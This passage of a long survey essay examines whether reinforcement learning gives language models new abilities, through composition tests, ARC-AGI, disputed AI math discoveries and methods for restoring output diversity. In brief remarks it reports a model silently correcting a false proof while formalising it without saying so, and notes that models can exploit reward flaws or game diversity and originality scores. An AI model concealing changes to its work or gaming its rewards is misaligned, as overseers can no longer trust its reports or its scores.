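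The compositional tests require two skills that the model has practised only separately. For example, the model learned to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of a polynomial, then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Training greatly improved many of the separate skills, but it did not improve results on this combination and improved most others only a little. The two best pairings gained 7.5 and 15 points, and replacing either skill with a related one cut those gains substantially.

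Yuan and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because the training contains no composed problems, which fits their own results for single functions. The string task also differs from OMEGA in an important way: its prompt spells out which functions to apply and in what order, so the model has to carry out a combination but not think of one. For OMEGA, Sun and colleagues chose problems where applying the two skills one after the other isn't enough, and the solver has to discover how they fit together. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on some of OMEGA's combined problems and test it on others.

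Transformative problems look familiar but need a different method. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's, which it can do by listing cases. In the test problem, it has to count the n-letter words it can make from three letters when there are n − 1 copies of each. Listing cases quickly becomes unmanageable, but it is easy to count the words that unlimited copies would allow and subtract those that can't be made. Unlimited copies would allow 3ⁿ words, and only the three that repeat a single letter n times are impossible, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

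Reinforcement learning rarely helped with transformative problems, and accuracy often stayed at zero. In one case, involving matrix rank, the starting model already solved 70% of the problems, and training on the usual method lowered this by 30 percentage points. Rewarding one successful method can apparently make a model worse at finding another.

Reinforcement learning may still find new methods despite these results. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) introduces DELTA, a set of invented programming problems that includes families of problems the starting model failed to solve in every sampled attempt. After a long period of almost no reward, training suddenly raised accuracy to nearly 100%. Gains on such problems are strong evidence of a new ability, though not proof. The result suggests that researchers who stop training early could miss such a jump.

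In Boden's terms, the evidence is strongest for simple combinational novelty, where a model has the parts and has practised putting similar parts together. Countdown is a better example than nested functions because the solver has to find the combination. Evidence for exploratory novelty is mixed, and solving a longer problem by a known method is a modest form of it. Reinforcement learning mostly failed on the transformational tests in *OMEGA*. Even if it had succeeded, the method would have been new only to the model, since the test's designers already knew it.

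### ARC-AGI and the rules behind right answers

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of whether a solver can infer an unfamiliar rule from very little information. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. For example, each first grid might contain several shapes and each second grid only the largest of them. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive games without instructions, so the solver has to experiment to learn how each game works and what the goal is.

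A solver can get the right answer without finding the intended rule. If the largest shape in every example grid is blue, "keep the blue shape" fits the examples as well as "keep the largest shape". The blue rule will also pass the test if the largest shape there is blue. To find out which rule a solver used, researchers have to examine its reasoning or design tests where the two rules give different answers.

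Sun and colleagues found a case of this in mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 10 points on one set of transformative problems, but the model's written reasoning showed that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simpler ones. They also studied DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix rank problems. As the problems got harder, the share of its reasoning made up of calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the share made up of guesses rose. The calculations it did do were more accurate on the harder problems, so the model seems to have had a reliable procedure that it often didn't use.

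Training examples can also encourage shortcuts. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), models wrote programs in arc-dsl, a small programming language for ARC-style grid puzzles. A handful of SFT examples that ruled out shortcuts taught the models to combine operations, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

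When one commercial model outscores another on ARC-AGI, we can't tell which stage of training caused the higher score. The two models can differ in size, pretraining text, example answers, reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning they do before answering, and the score reflects all of these together. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give the same test to copies of one model saved before and after each training stage.

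Ma and Anand made a similar comparison using open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. They found that SFT taught the models to combine operations, and that reinforcement learning preserved this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations. In the string experiment, by contrast, models trained with reinforcement learning on pairs of functions could also combine three and four. Even in small models, then, whether reinforcement learning extends to deeper combinations depends on the task and on what SFT has already taught.

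## Have these systems found results that no human had?

In Boden's terms, a result is historically creative only if nobody had it before. Most mathematics tests can't show this, because the people who set the problems already know the answers. A solution to an open problem can show it, as long as someone checks the solution. The systems that have solved open problems combine many kinds of training, so their successes don't show what RLHF or RLVR can do alone.

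### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath Tier 4, a test by the research group Epoch AI, consists of unpublished problems with known answers. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that every AI had failed to solve.

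The ten problems in First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, are closer to research. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of them had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. A model that solves one of these problems without seeing the solution is psychologically but not historically creative, because a person had already solved it.

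Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 problems that nobody had solved. A pre-release version of Astra solved two (3%) within the test's fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) across all attempts. Both rates are far below its score on Tier 4. The comparison is slightly unfair, because every Tier 4 problem has a known solution, while an open problem may not have one that anyone can find.

### The unit-distance problem

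The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is a good example because mathematicians have checked it and explained it in detail. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that for every ε > 0, the number stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians then published a simplified version of the disproof, which they had checked themselves, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). According to them, the model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then used another OpenAI tool to improve the presentation.

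Erdős's best arrangement was a square grid. Since 25 equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0², each point far enough from the edge has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five makes that distance 1.

These neighbours come from the way numbers factorise. The point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, and 5 factorises into two such numbers, (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which is exactly 1 away from zero. Every other prime that splits this way gives another choice of which factor to put on top, so the number of neighbours doubles with each prime. But each new prime is larger than the last and needs a larger grid, so the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n.

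The model's proof changes the number system instead of using ever larger primes. In some larger systems, called number fields, a prime such as 101 splits into many pairs of factors instead of one. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of pairs.

One difficulty is that the factors in these systems are often ideals, which are more general objects than numbers and fall into classes. Dividing one combination of ideals by another in the same class gives an ordinary number. If 1,000 combinations fall into 10 classes, at least one class contains 100 or more of them. The method therefore works if the combinations greatly outnumber the classes.

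A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of ever larger fields in which the number of classes grows no faster than cᶠ, for some fixed c. The number of combinations can grow faster, because the proof can use higher powers of the factors. Each field yields a set of points in many dimensions, and projecting it onto the plane keeps the unit distances.

To see why this breaks Erdős's limit, suppose that a field gives n = 10ᶠ points, each with 2ᶠ neighbours at distance 1. There are then 20ᶠ/2 pairs, or roughly n^1.30, and the exponent stays about the same as f grows. The actual exponent that Alon and colleagues calculate exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but that is enough to disprove the conjecture. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Will Sawin, one of the nine, later raised the exponent to about 1.014. The best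 known upper bound on the exponent is 4/3.

Computers have also checked the argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a version in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. The Lean version is 14,831 lines long and assumes only two results from earlier literature, which its authors compared by hand with the original sources.

### Known techniques or a new one?

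Most of the parts already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the argument about classes to work by Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and they note that mathematicians had already used similar sequences of fields to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. They describe letting the size of the field grow without limit in this problem as novel.

That step was less obvious than it sounds because, as Sawin explains, the natural calculation for any fixed field only reproduces Erdős's original bound, which gives no reason to expect that a different field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea intimidating because such constructions are hard to control and often fail.

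The nine disagree about how much originality the proof shows. Arul Shankar writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom was impressed, but notes that the proof "does not introduce any powerful new geometric tools". Timothy Gowers says he would have recommended it to a leading journal without hesitation, but he suspects an expert could have reconstructed it from a few short hints. He thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed a major new idea.

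Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had looked for one, though she sees no reason why anyone would have assembled such a group. Her claim is hard to test now that the experts have seen the answer.

On this evidence, the proof is combinational in Boden's sense, because it joins known techniques in a way nobody had tried on this problem. The result was new to everyone, and it has been useful. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers that build on it, including one by Bloom, Sawin and others that disproves another well-known conjecture for real numbers.

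Most experts believed that Erdős was right, yet the model spent most of its written reasoning looking for a counterexample. Shankar suggests that the model may have good intuition, a willingness to try long shots or a tendency to attempt constructions. If it does tend to attempt constructions, an approach that was unusual for mathematicians may have been typical of the model.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can, with the fluid's speed becoming infinite in a finite time.

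In OpenAI's example, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI says the example settles two of the official versions of the problem, C and D. The example doesn't show that a fluid can break down with no force acting on it.

Two mathematicians at Fudan University have since written a full account of the argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026), the first half, constructs a vortex that shrinks and speeds up. Keeping the vortex going would take a force that becomes infinite, which the problem doesn't allow.

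The second half, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026), removes this violent force by adding small, rapid ripples to the flow. A ripple's velocity averages to zero, but the momentum it carries depends on products of velocities, which don't average to zero. The ripples can therefore supply the momentum that the force would have provided. Further corrections reduce what remains to a smooth force.

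Mathematicians had used ripples in a similar way before, in a method called convex integration. Lei and Ren explain that these ripples, unlike the earlier ones, have to obey the motion of the vortex, which strengthens them before the fluid's viscosity damps them. This again looks like a known idea adapted to a new setting, although satisfying that constraint is a large part of the proof.

OpenAI also released a Lean version of the proof, which gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. For example, the written proof needs information about four extra derivatives to control a certain function, while the Lean proof needs five. Another step uses a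 different bound and argument.

Bastounis and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. They gave Astra a false proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked for a Lean version. Astra fixed the mistake without saying so and returned a correct proof. A Lean check can therefore confirm a theorem even when the written argument for it is wrong.

They don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

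Lei and Ren's account shows that specialists can follow and rebuild the written argument, which Lean couldn't show. Their version changes several steps, so it isn't a line-by-line check of OpenAI's paper. Others are already using the result. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) starts from OpenAI's solution and constructs similar breakdowns near any given smooth flow. Its theorem depends on OpenAI's, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

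### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems, so the company claims at least some progress on around 9% of them. It claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 results and special cases for another 27%.

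About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, came with complete Lean proofs. Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, when nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A correct proof could be worthless if the formal statement doesn't match the original problem. Suppose a Lean version of the unit-distance problem left out the requirement that the points be different. You could then put half of the n points at one spot and half at a spot one unit away, which gives n²/4 unit distances. Lean would accept the proof, but the proof wouldn't answer Erdős's question.

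People quickly found errors in the manuscripts. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error in one also affected the other two, and it revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in advanced mathematics. But the count includes only errors found by then, so it is weak evidence of how many remain.

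The claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed either proof, and that an independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings.

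One later result has had more outside checking. In October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. This is the first half of another Millennium Prize Problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five outside physicists that OpenAI had convened said on November 10 that it was satisfied that the Lean version of the proof addresses the right question. The committee doesn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hasn't released.

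That proof also builds on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He calls the proof a very important milestone, but doubts that AI will soon solve the second half of the problem, which has no comparable groundwork.

On November 20, Anthropic's Claude was involved in two further claims or in the teams that made them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down without any outside force.

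Two Hindustan Times articles differ on how far the Riemann proof has been checked. *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics have certified it, but *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the two teams had confirmed that either formal statement matches the real problem. The first article may refer only to a check of the code. Both articles say that the new fluid proof still lacked an outside check.

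### Disputed credit and rejected work

A theorem can be new even if its main idea isn't. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results by a pre-release version of Astra, and originally said that there had been no progress on the main result for these problems for at least a decade. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, experts disputed this for two of the ten.

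One of the two concerned how tightly spheres can fit together in high dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said its central argument came from a 2016 paper he had co-written, and accused OpenAI of research misconduct. OpenAI said it was meeting the usual academic standards and would make small updates to the paper.

The other proved that certain mathematical groups, called non-sofic groups, exist. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge and colleagues found that the key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The dispute is about who deserves credit and how large the advance was, not whether the theorem is true.

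In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (2026). But a Copenhagen group says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If Claude drew on those findings, people already knew the central idea. A search of the training data might miss this, because the idea could have come from a conversation.

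In other research, the difficulty is getting results that experts will accept. No program can check whether a research project has reached a worthwhile conclusion the way Lean can check a proof. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that the ability to run experiments isn't enough to do good research.

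### Which part of the system made the discovery?

A discovery doesn't show which stage of training made it possible. Astra and similar systems combine large-scale pretraining with RLVR, preference training, search and tools. RLVR seems the most likely source of their skill at proofs, since a program can check proofs. But in small open models, RLVR mostly made the model more reliable at finding solutions that the starting model could already find occasionally, and nobody outside the companies knows whether the same is true of systems as large as Astra.

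Making many attempts can also produce a rare result, even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that the Navier–Stokes project used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours and that they produced roughly 130 billion tokens. The agents exchanged messages, ran code and used stored material from the web, so their attempts weren't independent, and any of these aids could have affected the outcome.

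Other results needed far less computation. According to IBTimes Australia, OpenAI says the 372 results used an average of about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues think this rules out teams of that size. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, and a prompt can contain a decisive hint. Gowers points out that even "look for a counterexample" would have been valuable advice on the unit-distance problem.

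People can contribute in larger ways too. Alpöge says that he chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler problem that he understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't yet fully understand. Both therefore deserve credit for the proof, Alpöge for choosing the direction and Claude for much of the argument.

Researchers could separate these causes with an ablation, in which they remove one component of a system and repeat the task. No one appears to have published one for any of these discoveries. The closest comparison comes from the Erdős results, where Astra's total reportedly rose from two problems to five when all its attempts counted. That comparison changes the amount of effort but not the training, so it can't measure what RLVR or RLHF contributed.

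As with ARC-AGI, a better test would compare copies of one model saved before and after each training stage. Here, every copy would have the same tools and the same number of tokens, and the base model would also get example proofs in its prompt. OpenAI could use problems its models have already solved, as long as every copy was saved before the solutions appeared and none could search the web.

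## What restores variety and originality?

Every remedy for lost variety is based on an assumption about what caused the loss. If the assumption is correct, fixing that cause should restore variety. But a remedy can also work for other reasons, so its success doesn't prove that the assumption is correct.

### Asking for several answers at once

The simplest remedy changes only the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias, call it verbalized sampling. The user asks for five answers and a probability for each, instead of one answer. The user or a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. When the team asked for a US state this way, a model's list included California at 0.25, Alaska at 0.17, Maine at 0.15, Vermont at 0.12 and South Dakota at 0.11. If the list stopped there, the probabilities would add up to 0.80, and California would have a 31% chance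 (0.25/0.80) of being picked.

The idea is that a fine-tuned model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for five coffee jokes and their probabilities, it is a list that resembles the range of coffee jokes in the pretraining text.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on models from several companies, collecting 30 outputs per prompt, five per call. The table shows average semantic diversity, where 100% is the maximum.

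| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| Reasoning first, then five answers with probabilities | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

Verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer. Asking for a list without probabilities provided 59% of the gain for stories, 66% for poems and 89% for jokes. Most of the benefit therefore comes from asking for several answers together, and the probabilities add less.

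In another comparison, asking for probabilities didn't reliably help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions. GPT-4o scored 92.8% for coverage when told to list all the answers and 87.2% when the same prompt also asked for probabilities. An 8B Llama model scored 92.4% without probabilities and 93.8% with them.

Human readers also noticed the added variety. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of poems at 1.90 for single requests, 2.07 for lists and 2.39 for verbalized sampling. The automatic scores were therefore not measuring only superficial differences. The basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality somewhat, according to an AI judge, though less in larger models. Asking the model to reason first removed most of that loss, and in larger models it improved quality.

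The extra variety can make model-written training data more useful. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics problems with each kind of prompt, had another model solve them, and fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model on the solutions. The Qwen model's accuracy on three mathematics tests was 27.2% before fine-tuning. It fell to 26.1% with problems from single requests, but rose to 30.5% with problems from lists and 32.7% with problems from verbalized sampling.

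None of this confirms that typicality bias caused the original loss of variety. A list prompt should help whenever a model can still produce alternatives that it rarely gives, whatever made them rare. Zhang and colleagues also found that verbalized sampling increased variety in models that had gone through SFT but not yet preference training. Raters' choices between pairs of answers can't have reduced those models' variety.

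### Can a prompt undo what training did?

In one comparison, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. But Karouzos and colleagues conclude from their Olmo 3 experiments that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, just by changing how people use a finished model.

Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 separate answers to the same prompt, so no answer could affect another. Zhang and colleagues included answers from the same list, where the model has its earlier jokes in context and can avoid repeating them. Both teams averaged differences in meaning but used different models to represent meaning, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

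Both findings can be true. Training may make a model's answers to a single request less varied, while asking for a list avoids the problem without changing the model. Karouzos and colleagues found that variety mostly didn't return when they made the Think model skip its reasoning. They also cite Verine and colleagues, who found that raising the temperature can't recover the loss. Neither result concerns lists, so the conclusion is too broad.

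Verbalized sampling doesn't restore all the variety either, since about a third is still missing even by the 66.8% figure. A model could also produce nearly the same list every time, and then more calls would add little. Giving list prompts to every version of Olmo 3 would show how much variety each training stage hides and how much it removes.

### Raising the reward of rare answers

Other remedies change the training objective. One is to weaken the KL penalty, but this can't make a rare answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. *SAGE* (2026), which concerns RLVR, reports that loosening or removing the penalty can raise pass@k but often makes training unstable. The model may then exploit flaws in the reward or do worse on single attempts.

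GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. In the earlier example with four bear plots, C and D both had a reward of 1.2, but C stayed three times as likely as D because it started that way. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises D's reward just enough to make the two plots equally likely.

MARA first sets a threshold for a good answer. Among the sampled answers that reach it, the one with the highest probability under the reference model becomes the anchor, z. Each good answer y then gets a new reward:

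new reward = r(z) + β × log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their old rewards. With a threshold of 1.2 and β = 0.1, C is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1.2. D's reward becomes 1.2 + 0.1 × log(0.15/0.05), or about 1.31. At the optimum, C and D then each have a probability of 37%, instead of 49% and 16%.

The result depends heavily on the threshold. If it were 1.0, all four plots would count as good and each would end up with a probability of 25%, even though raters slightly preferred C and D. Among plots above the threshold, MARA therefore removes the effect of both quality and starting probability on the final probabilities.

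MARA worked well on the earlier RLVR task of producing a 1 or a 2, where many runs gave both numbers about equally often.

The results were weaker on chat prompts scored by a reward model, the experiment closest to RLHF. The baselines were GRPO and RLOO, another standard algorithm. The two versions of MARA each used a different direction of the KL penalty.

| Model | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity | Score from a second reward model |
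|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.01 | 0.220 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 0.193 | 1.32 |
| RLOO | 3.88 | 0.192 | 1.28 |
| MARA, usual penalty | 4.14 | 0.186 | 1.45 |
| MARA, reversed penalty | 4.62 | 0.193 | 1.60 |

The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the 4.62 suggests a real gain. Semantic diversity was no higher with MARA than with ordinary training and remained below its starting level. However, the second reward model, which was not used in training, still gave MARA's answers the highest scores, so it is less likely that MARA merely exploited flaws in the first one.

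GX-Chen and colleagues also applied MARA to a chemical language model that proposes drug molecules. In one task, MARA found an average of 6,834 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method. But MARA's molecules included 59 broadly different structures, compared with 67 for the standard method, so the larger set wasn't more varied in structure.

### Separating the two parts of the KL penalty

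Slocum and colleagues, who blame the KL penalty's single weight for the loss of variety, replace it with two in a method called Soft Preference Learning. It maximises

average reward + λ × entropy − β × cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is high when the model often gives answers that are unlikely under the reference model. If λ equals β, the last two terms add up to the ordinary KL penalty. A larger λ increases variety without changing the weight on closeness to the reference model.

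At the new optimum, each answer's probability is its ordinary optimal probability raised to the power β/λ, then rescaled. With β = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, this means taking square roots. Plot C falls from 49% to 36% and D rises from 16% to 21%. The combined share of the less-liked plots A and B also rises, from 35% to 43%, whereas MARA with a threshold of 1.2 would lower it to 27%.

Taking square roots has the same effect as applying a temperature of 2 to complete answers. Ordinary temperature applies to one token at a time, so an unlikely token early in an answer can ruin the rest. When Slocum and colleagues ran a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4, one story about a doctor broke down into stray symbols and fragments of code. Soft Preference Learning avoided such collapses even at much higher temperatures, although quality eventually fell.

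Doubling λ does little for minority opinions. In the earlier example of an 80% majority, it cuts the odds of the majority's answer from about a million to one to about a thousand to one. Matching the population's odds of 4 to 1 would require λ = 1, but Slocum and colleagues got the best results with λ well below that.

They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO on a 7B Mistral model, using human preferences from HH-RLHF. They made nine comparisons, each pairing one measure of quality with one of variety. Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine. In six of them, it also beat every other sampling method they tried.

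The comparisons also showed that distance in meaning is a flawed measure of variety. It kept growing as temperature rose, even when the text became nonsense, but an AI judge rated the most extreme outputs as less varied in content. A model trained to maximise this distance could therefore score well by writing badly.

To test mathematical problem-solving, Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model on UltraFeedback's GPT-4 preferences. DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard GSM8K problems with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher temperature by 4%. It needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. This fits the view that DPO had made some useful approaches too rare, although the comparison did not include the model before preference training.

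### Dividing the reward by frequency

To break the feedback loop that favours common answers, Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each answer's reward by the model's probability of producing that answer.

In practice, they estimate that probability from a group of samples. Suppose 1 and 2 are both correct answers, and a group of eight samples contains six 1s and two 2s. Each 1 receives a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each 2 receives 1/0.25, or 4. The average reward is 2, so GRPO makes the answer 2 more likely and the answer 1 less likely. Once each number appears four times, every answer receives a reward of 2 and neither has an advantage.

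Without a KL penalty, the method's target is probabilities proportional to the rewards. The four bear plots have rewards of 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.2, which add up to 4.4, so A and B would each get 23% and C and D would each get 27%. This is a problem for RLHF because rewards learned from comparisons have no natural zero. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes no preference, but it would give C and D 50% each and A and B 0%. RLVR avoids this problem when wrong answers get a reward of exactly zero.

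The method also requires a way to identify answers that are the same. Eight differently worded stories would each have a frequency of one in eight, even if seven shared a plot, so dividing by frequency would have no effect. A developer would first need to group the stories by plot.

Sinha and colleagues tested the idea on an agent moving through a grid with several equally rewarding areas. GRPO and FlowRL, a method designed to spread probability across good outcomes, both settled on one area, while GRPO with inverse probability scaling covered them all. Its error relative to the ideal distribution was 0.003, compared with 0.028 for the other two. In a four-dimensional grid, its advantage was much smaller, at 0.00037 compared with 0.00052. All three methods included an entropy bonus, so the bonus alone didn't keep GRPO and FlowRL from collapsing onto one area.

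Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse on reasoning tasks with several valid answers and on molecule design, with performance that matches or exceeds the baselines. The grid is the cleanest test of the explanation because the ideal distribution is known, but it involves no language.

### Paying for difference

Developers can also reward variety or originality directly. In diverse preference optimization, proposed by Lanchantin and colleagues in 2025, developers select training examples with diversity in mind. For the bear prompt, a developer could mark a good story with the rare plot D as preferred to a weaker one with the common plot A. Without any change to the DPO formula, the model would then learn to favour the rarer plot.

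Creative preference optimization, by Ismayilzada and colleagues, builds creativity into the training preferences. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2025) describes it as optimising measures that researchers commonly link to creative expression. Creative preference optimization and that paper's own method both depend on how well their measures identify good ideas. For example, a model rewarded for rare phrases could learn to write ones that make no sense.

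Franceschelli and Musolesi try to prevent this by scoring value and originality together:

score = log p(prompt | answer) − log p(answer | prompt)

The first term is high when a reader could guess the request from the answer, as with a poem that is recognisably a sonnet about the sea. The second raises the score of answers to which a frozen reference model assigns low probability. Both are averages per token, so length alone doesn't decide the score. To estimate the first term, a program adds a question such as "How would you describe this text?" after the answer and computes the probability that the model assigns to the original prompt.

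Under the formula alone, a model could earn a high score by writing gibberish. Suppose an ordinary story has an average log-probability of −1 and gives the prompt an average log-probability of −2. Its score is −2 − (−1) = −1. Random words might have an average of −9 and give the prompt an average of −5, for a score of −5 − (−9) = 4. The model might never learn to do this, because it learns only from its own outputs and rarely writes gibberish at first. A KL penalty adds some protection, and Franceschelli and Musolesi trained models both with and without one.

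They used the score as a reward for GRPO on poems, mathematics and NoveltyBench. They compared the results with the starting model and, where a task had its own reward, with a model trained only on that reward. They report that training with the score can improve both quality and diversity. But "original" here means unlikely under the reference model, so the score doesn't measure whether an answer already exists in the training text.

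Mathematics and code offer better protection because a program can check the answer whatever the bonus rewards. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, added a bonus for unusual attempts to RLVR. They represent each attempt by the average of the model's internal activations, h, and compute

bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

Here Σ summarises the directions in which the group's representations point, and includes a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose a group has eight attempts whose representations all have length 1, with seven pointing in the same direction and the eighth at a right angle to them. With a constant of 1, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2. A weight determines how much the bonus counts compared with a correct answer.

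Tuyls and colleagues first used the idea without training, to choose a varied subset from a large pool of attempts. This made checking a 14B Qwen model's attempts over 50% more efficient on four sets of mathematics and programming problems. The model still had to write the whole pool, so the method saved no computing power, but it could save money when experts do the checking.

They then trained a 7B instruction-tuned Qwen model with the bonus. On the 2024 AIME, this model solved as many problems in 80 attempts as a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved in 256. They report that the bonus eliminated the usual drop in pass@k below the starting model's at large k. Unlikeliness, a method that promotes correct but rare solutions, did slightly better on the AIME below 64 attempts, and the new bonus did better above that. Pass@k counts only correct answers, so the model couldn't raise it merely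 by giving unusual ones.

### More known answers or new ones?

Verbalized sampling involves no training, so it can only add variety among answers the model could already give. MARA and inverse probability scaling change the model, but they act only on good answers that appear in its samples. If plot D never appears during training, neither method can reward it.

Given repeated attempts, models trained with Soft Preference Learning solved more hard problems than models trained with DPO. The simplest explanation is that Soft Preference Learning preserved approaches the starting model already had and that DPO made too rare.

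Representation-based exploration could go further, because it also gives a bonus to wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from ordinary GRPO, but a bonus would still push it towards less familiar attempts, one of which might eventually work.

Tuyls and colleagues found that the trained model's responses were much less likely under the base model, and they see this as a way to go beyond sharpening. Of these remedies, theirs provides the best evidence that training can reach new solutions, but it isn't conclusive. An unlikely response may contain a familiar method in unusual words. As in other pass@k comparisons, a problem that looks newly solved may also be one the starting model solves very rarely. A better test would use invented tasks, such as the nested string functions.

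There is less evidence about originality than about variety. Zhang and colleagues took their poem and story tasks from Lu and colleagues, but measured how much the outputs differed from one another, not how much of their text already existed online. Running Lu and colleagues' phrase search on the same outputs would show whether verbalized sampling makes a model write new text or only use a wider range of existing phrases.
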